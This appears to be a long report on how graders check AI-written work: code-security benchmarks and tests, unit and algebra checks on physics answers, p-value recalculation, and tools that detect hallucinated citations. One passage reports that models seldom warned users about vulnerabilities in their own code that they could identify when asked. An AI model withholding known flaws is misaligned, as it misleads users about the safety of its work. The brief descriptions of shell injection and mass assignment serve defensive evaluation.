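Across all 20 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the nearby examples were secure and in 42% when they were insecure. The experiment also included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which LSCBench did not test. The share of attempts with secure code fell by at least 25 percentage points for each of the five models, and by 35.4 points on average.

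These tasks measured only whether the code compiled and withstood one known attack, not whether it worked. The sample was also small, with 20 pairs from five projects, and the researchers chose places where similar code existed. The comparison within each pair is still convincing because nothing else about the task changed.

The effect was much smaller when the existing code was unrelated to the new program. In a second experiment, three of the models wrote web services in a folder that already contained independent services. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing services lowered the share of working, secure programs by an average of 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

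Telling the models to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. METR's maintainers had rejected some patches for ignoring a project's conventions, so an instruction that makes code easier to maintain could also make it less secure. Warnings about copying bugs or general security reminders narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points.

The models could often recognise these faults afterwards. Sun and colleagues asked three of them whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the vulnerability in 75.8% of cases, GLM-5.3 in 69.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. Without that question, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 never did. Asking for a review is therefore an extra filter that takes little effort. But the researchers asked only about vulnerable code,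 so they did not measure how often a model would raise a false alarm about secure code.

### What a static analyzer can detect

A static analyzer searches code for vulnerabilities without running it, so nobody has to write an attack first. The simplest rules match risky patterns. A rule that flags every YAML parser built without `SafeConstructor` would have caught Kimi K3's mistake. It would also raise a false alarm on a program that reads only its own settings file, which no attacker can change.

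With more elaborate rules, the analyzer marks values that come from a user and traces them through each assignment and function call. It issues a warning if a marked value reaches a dangerous operation without passing through an approved safeguard.

Another LSCBench task suits this method. A Java service had to connect a storage device by running the system's `mount` command with paths taken from stored records. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 combined the command and paths into one line and passed it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. An attacker who stored a path containing a semicolon and a second command could make the server run that command too. The other four models passed the paths as separate arguments, which the shell never interprets. An analyzer can detect this difference by tracing the stored path to the shell.

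The password in syft's reports is much harder to catch this way, because no hostile input is involved and the program is supposed to print its settings. The analyzer would need a rule marking that particular field as secret, and the models had overlooked that it was secret. In LocalAI, an analyzer could flag any path from a user to a file-reading operation, but it could not determine which folder users may read. It might also keep flagging the code after the fix unless someone had configured it to treat the new check as a safeguard.

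LSCBench provides no detection or false-alarm rates for static analyzers. Wu and colleagues attacked the running programs instead, because they consider analyzers too dependent on patterns in the text. A grader should therefore test an analyzer on the kind of code being graded before relying on it.

An analyzer would need a very high detection rate to filter code like LSCBench's effectively. Of every 1,000 working solutions from Claude Fable 5, about 276 were secure and 724 were vulnerable. Suppose an analyzer caught half of the vulnerable solutions and wrongly flagged a tenth of the secure ones. It would pass 248 secure solutions and 362 vulnerable ones, so 59% of what it passed would still be vulnerable. Even if it flagged no secure solutions, it would have to catch about 96% of the vulnerable ones to bring that share below 10%.

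False alarms become the main problem in ordinary code. If only 36 of 1,000 solutions were vulnerable, the same analyzer would find 18 of them and wrongly flag about 96 secure ones.

### Attacks written in advance

A prewritten exploit is an attack that testers prepare before they see the code. For example, to test whether a web service lets users read forbidden files, Sun and colleagues placed a marker file outside the folder that users may access. They then requested the file with its path written plainly, in encoded characters or with backslashes. The service counted as vulnerable only if it revealed the marker file or wrote the attacker's data outside the folder.

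A successful attack of this kind is strong evidence of a vulnerability because the forbidden thing has happened, but a failed attack shows only that those inputs did not work. Sometimes one vulnerability hides another. In one of the web services, anyone could read private notes because the program never checked who was requesting them. A separate test for poorly protected data found nothing, although the code had that weakness too.

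Prewritten exploits are most useful against code with partial protection, which someone reading quickly can easily mistake for secure code. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of AI-written programs that had failed security tests. Nine of the ten input-handling failures came from programs that had a safeguard, such as a list of blocked words or a length limit, but it did not cover the attack.

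Security tests can be too strict in the same way as functional tests. Zhao and colleagues reviewed every security test by hand and rewrote those that depended on details of the developer's fix.

Some outcomes are hard to check with a fixed rule. For example, a program that returns nothing when given a forbidden file path may have refused the path at once, which is secure, or tried to open the file and failed, which is not. Patir and colleagues therefore gave an AI judge, GPT-5 nano, a record of each run along with the code, the attack and the required outcome. They compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers on 307 functional and security tests. The reviewers failed about 9% of the results the judge passed, and the judge failed about 11% of the results the reviewers passed. That may be accurate enough for comparing models, but Patir and colleagues do not consider the judge a substitute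 for human security review.

The main difficulty with prewritten exploits is that they require an expert who knows which attack to write. Every vulnerability in LSCBench was already known, but its experts still needed 20 to 45 minutes to review each scenario. A grader with new code has no list of known vulnerabilities, though general attacks on logins, file paths and databases can be reused across many programs.

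### What manual testing found after the scanners

*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, compared automated scanning with penetration testing, in which a person attacks a program by hand and adapts each attempt to what the last one revealed. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote the server side of five common features: logins, user roles, file uploads, payments and webhooks (automatic messages from other services). Khan examined the code with static analyzers and with scanners that probe a running program, then attacked it manually.

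The static analyzers mainly found problems in the programs' configuration. Manual testing then uncovered three more serious kinds of fault. One was mass assignment, in which a program stores every field that a user sends, so someone who adds a field such as `role: admin` to an ordinary profile update may become an administrator. Khan also found steps in an unsafe order, as when a program acts on a message before checking who sent it. The third was server-side request forgery, which almost every attempt in LSCBench had also failed to prevent.

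These faults are hard for a general scanner to detect because storing a field or fetching an address is normal behaviour. Whether it is dangerous depends on which fields users are allowed to change and which addresses the server is allowed to contact. A person who understands the program's purpose can work out these rules and test whether the code enforces them.

The study covers five features and three models that are no longer current, so it is better evidence of what kinds of fault scanners miss than of how many. It also supports the warning against trusting code just because it runs. DeepSeek V3.2's programs built successfully more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but they were the most vulnerable of all three models' programs, and some let one user reach another user's data. Khan recommends treating AI-written server code as untrusted until someone has checked it, like anything a stranger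 types into a web form.

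## Checking units, dimensions and arithmetic

Software can check the units in a written calculation and redo its arithmetic, even though it can't run the calculation like a program. Unit checks rely on dimensions, which are kinds of quantity, such as length. A unit is a standard amount of a dimension, such as a metre or a mile. The checker gives each quantity a vector, which lists one exponent per base dimension. Mass, length and time are enough for mechanics. The International System of Units adds electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity.

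| Quantity | Unit | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | kg | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Velocity | m/s | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Acceleration | m/s² | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Force | N | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Energy | J | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Torque | N·m | 1 | 2 | −2 |

Multiplying two quantities adds their dimension vectors, and dividing subtracts them. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies every exponent in its vector by that power, so a square root halves them. Adding, subtracting or equating two quantities requires identical vectors.

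In the drainage formula, h has the vector (0, 1, 0) and g has (0, 1, −2), so h/g has (0, 0, 2). The square root halves this to (0, 0, 1), which is a time. The 2 under the root is a pure number, so it doesn't affect the vector.

The same rules can find unknown exponents. Suppose the time a stone takes to fall is C × h^p × g^q, where C is a pure number. The length exponents must add up to zero, so p + q = 0, and the time exponents give −2q = 1. The time is therefore C × √(h/g). The equations don't determine C, which is √2. Such equations are always linear, so a computer can solve them exactly. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) describes a program that searches for formulas to fit data. The program solves all the dimensional equations in one pass and discards impossible formulas before the computationally intensive fitting starts.

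### An error the check catches and several it misses

Suppose an AI system has to find the force that brings a 1,000 kg car from rest to 20 m/s in 8 seconds. The acceleration is 2.5 m/s², so F = ma gives 2,500 N. If the system multiplies the mass by the velocity instead, it gets 20,000. Force, on the left side of its equation, has the vector (1, 1, −2), but mass times velocity, on the right, has (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, −1). The checker rejects the equation because the time exponents differ.

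The car then brakes from 20 m/s with a constant force of 5,000 N. The work done by the brakes equals the kinetic energy, so Fd = ½mv², and the stopping distance is d = mv²/(2F) = 40 metres. The vector of mv²/F is (1, 2, −2) − (1, 1, −2) = (0, 1, 0), which is a length, as a distance should be.

If the AI system loses the factor of 2, it gets 80 metres, which still passes the dimension check because it is a length. A wrong sign also passes. On a hill that pulls the car forward with 1,000 N, the net braking force is 4,000 N and the car stops in 50 metres. If the system adds the two forces instead of subtracting them, it gets 33 metres, which is also a length.

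The check also can't detect when a formula doesn't suit the situation. Suppose a 1,000 kg boat cuts its engine at 20 m/s, and the water's drag starts at 5,000 N and falls in proportion to the boat's speed. The boat drifts mv²/F = 80 metres, where F is the initial drag. This formula is correct here, though it was wrong for the car. The car's formula would give only 40 metres.

Torque and energy have the same dimensions, because the energy delivered is the torque multiplied by the angle turned, and angles in radians count as pure numbers. A dimensional check therefore misses calculations that wrongly add the two. For example, a mechanic who pushes with 200 N on the end of a half-metre wrench applies a torque of 100 N·m. A calculation that adds this to 100 joules of energy passes the check, although the sum is meaningless.

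*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026), a physics-education paper, describes matching dimensions as necessary but not sufficient for a plausible equation. It gives the buoyant force on a submerged object as ρgV, where ρ is the fluid's density and V is the displaced volume. Using the object's density instead would give the object's weight, and the units would still match.

Irrelevant quantities can also pass a dimensional check. In *AI Buckingham*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) studied a generator that pushes a conducting fluid through a magnetic field. Dimensional analysis of six quantities gave two independent dimensionless combinations but did not show which mattered. Data from 483 simulations showed that one combination was enough to predict the fluid's speed, and that the magnetic field had almost no effect within the range tested.

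### Libraries, compilers and ambiguous symbols

Pint, a Python library, attaches a unit to each number and applies these rules as the program runs. It converts between equivalent units, so it treats a joule and a kg·m²/s² as the same. It checks only the lines that run, so an error in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed.

A compiler can check the whole program before it runs. *Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) describes a design in which a programmer declares that one input is in kilograms and another in metres per second, and the compiler infers that their product is in kg·m/s. It then rejects F − mv. Haynes relies on Andrew Kennedy's result that if a program's dimensional equations have a solution, they have a most general one, from which every other solution follows. The programmer can therefore leave many units for the compiler to work out.

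Both tools depend on someone assigning the right dimensions at the start. The letter k can stand for a drag coefficient in kg/s, which makes m/k a time, or for a spring's stiffness in kg/s², which makes m/k the square of a time. A program that mistook one for the other would reject a correct equation. Cheng and colleagues' system uses a language model to interpret the problem and checks the dimensions against a reference collection of 247 physical quantities.

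### Quantities in ordinary prose

Most AI-written reports don't label their quantities for a checker, so software has to extract them from sentences. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) tested UnitGraph Verifier, a program that compares a sentence from a scientific paper with an AI-written summary of it. A library called quantulum finds each number and unit, and a hand-written list standardises abbreviations such as M for moles per litre. The program then pairs each quantity in the summary with one in the source.

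If the dimensions in a pair differ, the program reports a unit error. For example, a summary might change a drug concentration from 12 nM to 12 mg/mL. nM measures molecules per volume and mg/mL measures mass per volume, so converting between them requires the drug's molar mass. If the dimensions match but the values differ by a factor of ten or more, the program reports a scale error, as when 92% becomes 9.2%. A change from 24 to 48 hours passes both checks. Other rules check for reversed comparisons and claims the source doesn't make.

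Zhang tested the program on 1,500 sentence pairs. Its F1 score was 0.620 for unit errors and 0.612 for scale errors, and it averaged 0.537 across all five verdicts, including "correct". Quantulum and Pint without the extra rules averaged 0.385, but did better on scale errors (0.708).

An F1 score combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, so a score of 0.620 could mean that the program caught 45% of the unit errors without a false alarm, or that it caught all of them but more than half its alarms were false. The scores still suggest that comparing dimensions helps. Quantulum and Pint scored 0.548 for unit errors, compared with 0.437 for a simple text search that flagged any number and unit missing from the source.

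The program also rejected many correct summaries. It accepted only 48.1% of those in which Zhang had rewritten quantities in equivalent units, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K. The conversion rules are exact, so most of these false rejections presumably arose when the program extracted or paired the quantities.

AI judges did much better on this test. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.973 and had a perfect score on unit errors. These scores may be slightly too high, because AI models wrote and labelled the summaries, and Opus itself settled the 140 cases where the two labelling models disagreed. But a person who labelled 50 of the summaries agreed with 47 of the labels.

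A small language model trained for the task averaged 0.899, and adding the program's verdicts did not improve it. The conversion rules were more useful for producing training examples. The trained model had accepted only 36.5% of the summaries with equivalent units, and training it on extra examples made with the rules raised this to 98.2%. A grader who has a good AI judge therefore gains little from a unit checker on prose like this, though the checker's verdicts are repeatable and easy to trace.

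The program was almost no use on general scientific claims. On 206 claims from another collection, its accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 51.0% for accepting every claim. Few of the errors in those claims involved units or orders of magnitude.

### Checking every step of a calculation

Extraction is easier if the AI system writes its calculation in a fixed format. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model build its solutions from a library of 128 mathematical and scientific functions and 15 logical operations. Each step names a function, its inputs and the result with its unit.

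For each step, the verifier confirms that the inputs are of the right type, recalculates the result to within one part in 100,000, and uses Pint to compare the units. A second AI model, called a process reward model, then scores the steps that pass and judges whether they make sense for the problem.

Zi and colleagues tested the reward model with and without the verifier on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions, some with a faulty step. On average across its four parts, the reward model alone correctly judged 58% of the faulty solutions and 85% of the sound ones. Adding the verifier raised these figures to 64% and 88%, and the overall score from 68.8 to 74.2.

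The paper does not measure how much the dimension check contributed on its own. The check probably contributed little in this test, because most of the problems are pure mathematics and have no physical units. In a separate test on physics and chemistry problems, the verifier improved results by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Zi and colleagues attribute this partly to catching unit errors, but they did not repeat the test with only the dimension check switched off. Some figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its tables, so small differences in the results deserve little weight.

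When the system searched for solutions to competition problems, the verifier reduced the number of steps the reward model had to score by 28%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.0% to 82.6%. A check that takes almost no computing time can therefore be worth running even if most of the errors it catches are simple.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is 9 joules. A model calculates the momentum instead and gets 6 kg·m/s. The verifier accepts this step because it checks the result against the function the model chose rather than the question, and 6 kg·m/s is the correct momentum. Requiring the final answer to be in joules would catch this mistake, but not the use of the final velocity in place of the initial one.

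The library also has gaps. It covered 94.2% of the steps in the benchmark solutions, but the verifier had to leave 38.5% of the operations in geometry problems to the reward model. The system uses a small language model to read the given quantities from the question, and that model missed or misread something in about one problem in 20.

### Redoing the algebra

A program that redoes the algebra can catch some errors that unit checks miss. If an AI system starts from Fd = ½mv² but loses the factor of 2 and gives d = mv²/F, the units are still correct, but a computer algebra system solving the same equation would get d = mv²/(2F). This check would not catch the error if the AI system had started from Fd = mv².

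*Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on TPBench, a set of physics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each problem. The researchers ran each final formula on five test inputs and treated solutions with identical results as the same answer. For each distinct answer, an AI agent broke the solution into about eight steps. It recalculated 83% of the steps by writing short scripts for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and then judged the solution. The system chose the solution with the best verdicts.

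On the 11 hardest problems, a single attempt was right 29.3% of the time. Choosing the most common answer solved four problems, and the SymPy method solved six. Having the same model judge the solutions without SymPy solved only three. A perfect selector would have solved seven, because the other four problems had no correct solution among the 50 attempts.

The gap between the SymPy method and choosing the most common answer is just two problems. On the 14 problems one level easier, the SymPy method solved 10 and choosing the most common answer solved 11. The SymPy agent also examined each solution step by step, so not all of its advantage over the plain judge comes from the algebra. Gao and colleagues do not report what share of the errors it caught.

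It did catch an error in a cosmology problem, where an average was wrong by a factor of σ, a measure of how much the density of matter varies. A unit check would have missed this mistake because σ has no units in that problem.

SymPy handles ordinary algebra and calculus well but approximations only partly. It has no general method for the tensor calculations of relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory. The agent sometimes marked a solution down for correct but advanced steps that SymPy could not verify. A grader should treat "could not check" as a separate verdict from "wrong".

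### Recalculating p-values

For about a decade, psychologists have checked published papers by recalculating the reported statistics. A program called statcheck finds significance tests in a paper and recalculates the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. If a paper reports t(28) = 1.70, p = .03, statcheck flags the result because a t-value of 1.70 with 28 degrees of freedom implies a p-value of about .10. The mistake matters because only the reported p-value is below .05, the usual threshold for significance.

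Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used the program statcheck to check more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. It could read results from just over half of the articles. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, reports an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%. That figure includes consistent results that the program correctly passed, so it is not the share of errors caught.

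Statcheck tests only whether the three numbers agree. It can't identify which one is wrong or whether the researchers chose a suitable test. It also raises some false alarms. A one-tailed test looks for an effect in one direction only, and *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do* explains that the program wrongly flags such a test when the effect goes the other way. In the example above, the correct p-value would then be about .95. Corrected results, such as those adjusted because a study ran many tests, can also trigger false alarms.

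Two journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, made statcheck part of peer review. Nuijten and Wicherts, in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, compared them with two similar journals that had not, before and after the change. Their preregistered study covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics. Adopting statcheck was associated with a steep decline in inconsistent p-values.

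The comparison with other journals makes a general trend a less likely explanation, but the two journals were not chosen at random and may have introduced other reforms. An author can also remove an inconsistency by changing the wrong number. The study is good evidence that a simple check can reduce reporting inconsistencies before publication, but weaker evidence that the underlying analyses improved.

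### Why physics has no Lean kernel

Lean can check physics once someone has written it formally. *Lean4Physics* (2025) describes PhysLib, a library that defines the seven base units in Lean and proves rules for calculating with them. *Construction-Verification* (2026) contrasts Lean with computer algebra systems, which calculate results but do not check that each step follows from the axioms. With a library like PhysLib, Lean could confirm that the stopping distance follows from Fd = ½mv².

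A proof assistant's kernel cannot confirm that Fd = ½mv² describes a braking car. That depends on whether the braking force is constant, whether the road is level and whether air resistance matters. A physicist judges this from the description of the situation and experience of similar cases. The equation then enters the formal proof as an assumption, and the kernel accepts whatever follows from it.

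Mathematics has a similar gap between an informal claim and its formal statement, but the informal claim is usually fairly precise. A physics problem describes part of the world and leaves out most of the detail. The drainage report went wrong in translating the problem into its starting equation, which ignored the narrowing of the jet.

Researchers who classify AI errors in physics also separate the choice of equations from the calculations that follow. *PhysMaster* (2025) distinguishes conceptual errors, such as a wrong law or an unjustified assumption, from analytical ones, such as mistakes in algebra or unit conversion. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad problems, has separate categories for misreading the set-up and for applying a law outside its valid conditions. Unit checks and recalculation mainly catch analytical errors, which are mostly effort-limited. Conceptual errors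 are more often knowledge-limited.

*Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is not yet a reliable automatic way to check the translation of a problem from ordinary language into formulas. The paper's system, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 23.5 out of 30 on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, which would have placed it 14th among 406 contestants. It used an AI reviewer to look for physically unreasonable results. Without the reviewer, its average score over five attempts fell to 22.4, a drop only slightly larger than the usual variation between attempts.

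## Checking that cited works exist

Whether a cited work exists has a definite answer, whereas physicists can disagree about whether an assumption is reasonable. It is a separate question whether the cited work supports the claim. Citation lookups still raise many false alarms because reference lists are untidy and no database is complete.

### From a PDF to a verdict

To look up references, a program first has to find the reference list in the document, usually a PDF, and split it into entries. An entry may continue in the next column or on the next page, so the program has to rejoin the pieces. It then parses each entry, labelling the authors, title, year, journal and any identifier. The most common identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each work. Papers on the preprint server arXiv each have an arXiv number.

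Every journal has its own reference style, so fixed parsing rules often fail. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) compared parsers for their tool CiteTracer. A rule-based parser extracted the authors with 85.6% accuracy, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

Next, the lookup searches one or more databases. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) starts with Crossref, which has records of more than 140 million works. If the best match is poor or has discrepancies, it also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searches downloaded copies of three databases that mostly cover computer science and related fields. It works offline, so reviewers don't have to upload a confidential manuscript.

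The program then scores how well the entry matches each record. Both tools calculate title similarity as 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. A 50-character title with two wrong letters scores 0.96. HalluCiteChecker accepts a reference if its title scores at least 0.9. It ignores author names because reference lists often shorten them or replace them with "et al."

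Finally, the lookup returns a verdict. "Verified" means the entry matches a record, "mismatch" means a record matches only in part, and "not found" means no record closely matches the entry.

### A real title with the wrong authors

In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues describe a submission that cited "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", with an arXiv number, as the work of Robert Huben and four others. They found that the cited paper exists, but none of those five people wrote it.

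HalluCiteChecker would presumably find the title, give it a similarity of 1 and accept the entry. CheckIfExist also looks for the real authors' surnames in the entry. It would find none, so the author score would be 0 out of 100. When the title matches well but the authors don't, the tool calculates its confidence as

title score − ½ × (100 − author score) = 100 − 50 = 50.

It then subtracts 20 points for the author mismatch and at least 10 for each name that doesn't belong, which uses up the remaining 50 points.

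A low score helps here only if the tool also shows the reason for it. CheckIfExist lists the suspicious names and CiteTracer identifies the faulty field, so an author can correct the entry. The tool in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels a reference "fake" if any main field doesn't match the record, which a user could easily take to mean that the paper doesn't exist.

Identifiers need the same comparison. Another entry that Esau and colleagues list would pass a check that its arXiv number exists, but the number belongs to a paper with a different title and different authors.

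References that mix real and invented details are common. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 faulty references in papers from NeurIPS 2025. Two thirds were completely invented, and the rest contained something real. All 100 had errors in several fields.

### Why "not found" does not mean "invented"

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from four collections of papers. Their first search, by title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, left 4.9% unmatched. Using a language model to remove entries that were probably not academic works reduced this to 2.33%, and a second attempt at extracting the titles reduced it to 1.54%. More than two thirds of the references the first search missed were therefore either non-academic sources or entries the parser had misread.

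The team searched Google Scholar for the rest, and some genuine references still had no match. Some references were already unmatched before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so AI systems can't have invented all of them. When the researchers inspected examples, they found formatting problems and works that the main databases don't list.

Databases built around journal articles often lack books, technical reports and web pages. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, reports that its tool would flag a reference if the authors had translated a foreign title into English.

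CiteTracer gives a separate verdict, "potential", to entries that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts, and a person then has to check them. The verdict covers blog posts and software pages, name variants such as Kate for Katherine, and details that no database records.

A checker can also make the opposite mistake and accept an invented work, because such a work can acquire a database entry. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that they could not link to any real publication. Their own method accepts a reference if several papers cite the same title, so it would accept an invented one that several papers had repeated.

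### Five tools on the same references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five openly available tools on the reference lists of three documents. They had checked all 104 references by hand and judged 33 problematic. The 33 included entries with the wrong title, authors, journal or DOI, and works that nobody could verify.

The table gives their counts and two rates calculated from them. Precision is the share of a tool's flags that were right, and recall is the share of problematic references that it flagged.

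| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 97% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 94% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 88% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 73% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 55% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 problematic references, as one might expect from a tool that compares only titles. Overall, 32% of the references were problematic, and the share was no higher among those HalRef flagged. HalRef is designed for papers in one conference format, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

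The sample has only 33 problematic references, so HalluCiteChecker's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because 26 of the 33 came from one document and may share the same kinds of fault. Testing on another document could easily change the order of the top three tools. The high rate of false alarms is a more reliable finding, since even HalluCiteChecker flagged 28% of the good references.

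Precision would be much lower on an ordinary reference list, where far fewer than a third of the entries are problematic. At the rates in the table, if 10 of 1,000 references were problematic, RefChecker would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 500 good ones.

### Why developers report better results

Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit on two collections. Its precision was 94.7% and its recall 97.1% on the first, which contained 3,586 sound references and 2,500 fakes made by altering real ones. On the second, which contained 2,889 sound and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts, recall was 95.1% but precision fell to 74.9%. Li and colleagues report that CiteTracer correctly classified 97.6% of 2,450 synthetic references and caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected.

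These two tools, which Badalova and Mayr did not test, may be better than the five in the table. But the developers' tests were also easier in some ways. Synthetic references start from clean database records, so they include few of the obscure reports and translated titles that cause false alarms. Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which flagged none of the sound references in the first collection but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second.

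Extracting references from a PDF adds more errors. CiteTracer wrongly flagged 3.3% of sound references as hallucinated when it received them as structured data, and 6.8% when it extracted them from a PDF.

The proportion of fakes also affects precision. CiteAudit flagged 3.8% of the sound references in its first collection and 5.2% in its second. Despite this small change, its precision fell by 20 percentage points, mainly because fakes made up 41% of the first collection and only 14% of the second. CiteTracer's real-world collection contained no sound references, so it measured only recall, and a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

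Results also depend on what counts as an error. Hallucinator caught 88% of the problematic references in Badalova and Mayr's test but only about a quarter of the hallucinated ones in Li and colleagues' test. It judges references by their title and authors, but about two thirds of the hallucinated references that Li and colleagues created had their one error elsewhere, such as in the year or journal. CiteTracer, by contrast, sorts errors into the same categories that its makers used to build the test.

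The developers' collections are much larger than Badalova and Mayr's, but Badalova and Mayr had no tool of their own in the comparison. A grader who plans to rely on any of these tools should first try it on a few dozen hand-checked references from the relevant field.

### GPTZero's scan of conference papers

In December 2025, GPTZero ran its own tool on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The tool flagged 90 papers for at least one citation that seemed not to exist online, and people confirmed a hallucinated citation in 50 of them, according to GPTZero. They confirmed none in the other 40, or 44% of the flagged papers. GPTZero gives no figure for fakes in the 210 papers the tool passed, so we can't tell how many it missed. Three to five reviewers had already assessed each of the 50 papers, and most of these reviewers had not noticed the fakes.

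GPTZero sells the tool, and The Decoder notes that the company used its later scan of NeurIPS papers to promote the tool. Some of the confirmed "hallucinations" are also ambiguous. One reference has the right authors and conference but a slightly different title and the wrong year, errors that a careless person could also have made.

Two groups with competing tools found that GPTZero's tool raised many more false alarms. In Shi and colleagues' test, it caught 72% of the fake references but flagged 47% of the sound references from real manuscripts. In Li and colleagues' test, it caught about two thirds of the fakes and flagged 37% of the sound references.

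These rates are hard to reconcile with the scan. A tool that wrongly flagged even 5% of sound references would flag about 87% of papers with 40 references, yet GPTZero's tool flagged only 30% of the papers. The rates may differ because GPTZero counted only citations for which the tool found nothing online, while the other groups counted every mismatch.

The scan may also overstate how common the problem was at the conference. People confirmed a hallucinated citation in one in six of the papers GPTZero scanned, but Li and colleagues say ICLR rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references, about 3% of the 19,525 it received. GPTZero's sample may not have been representative, and ICLR may have applied a stricter standard. Authors also withdrew more than 5,000 papers, which may have included some with fake references.

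### How common invented references have become

Maxim Topaz's audit of biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

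The true rates are probably higher. Badalova and Mayr explain that the audit could check only the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the details attached to that identifier didn't match the reference and the title was missing from the major databases. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz's team estimated how many of its detections were correct, but not how many fabricated references it missed.

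Zhao and colleagues measured the share of unmatched references before AI writing tools became common and treated any later increase as an estimate of the share that was invented. This avoids counting ordinary errors as inventions, but it can't show which references are fake. By August 2025, the estimated share was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). If those trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

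Both studies found that the problem grew steeply, but their counts differ, so its growth is more certain than its size. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The audit's method would miss an invented reference that had no identifier, and Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if databases were slow to list recent genuine works.

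Neither study proves that an AI system invented any particular reference. Topaz's team also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake research papers. But Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which suggests that AI is a major cause.

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A grader who checks a few references from each paper will therefore miss many fakes.

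### How conferences and arXiv use the check

ICLR acknowledges that its 2026 lookup had a "significant false positive rate". Area chairs, who each oversee a group of papers, examined the flagged references. The program chairs, who run the selection process, then checked them again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

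ACL, a leading conference on language processing, ran its automated check much later. In 2026 it rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after a final check found that they cited works that didn't exist. ACL says in its statement that senior organisers reviewed every flagged citation. The rule against such citations applies whether a person or an AI system wrote the reference. ACL mentions no appeal in the statement, and under an update the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. The organisers acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans.

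ACL did not name the tool in its statement. David Jurgens, one of the four chairs who signed the statement, also wrote HalRef, which flagged 53 of the 71 good references in Badalova and Mayr's test. Rejecting papers based only on the tool's output would have been reckless, whichever tool ACL used.

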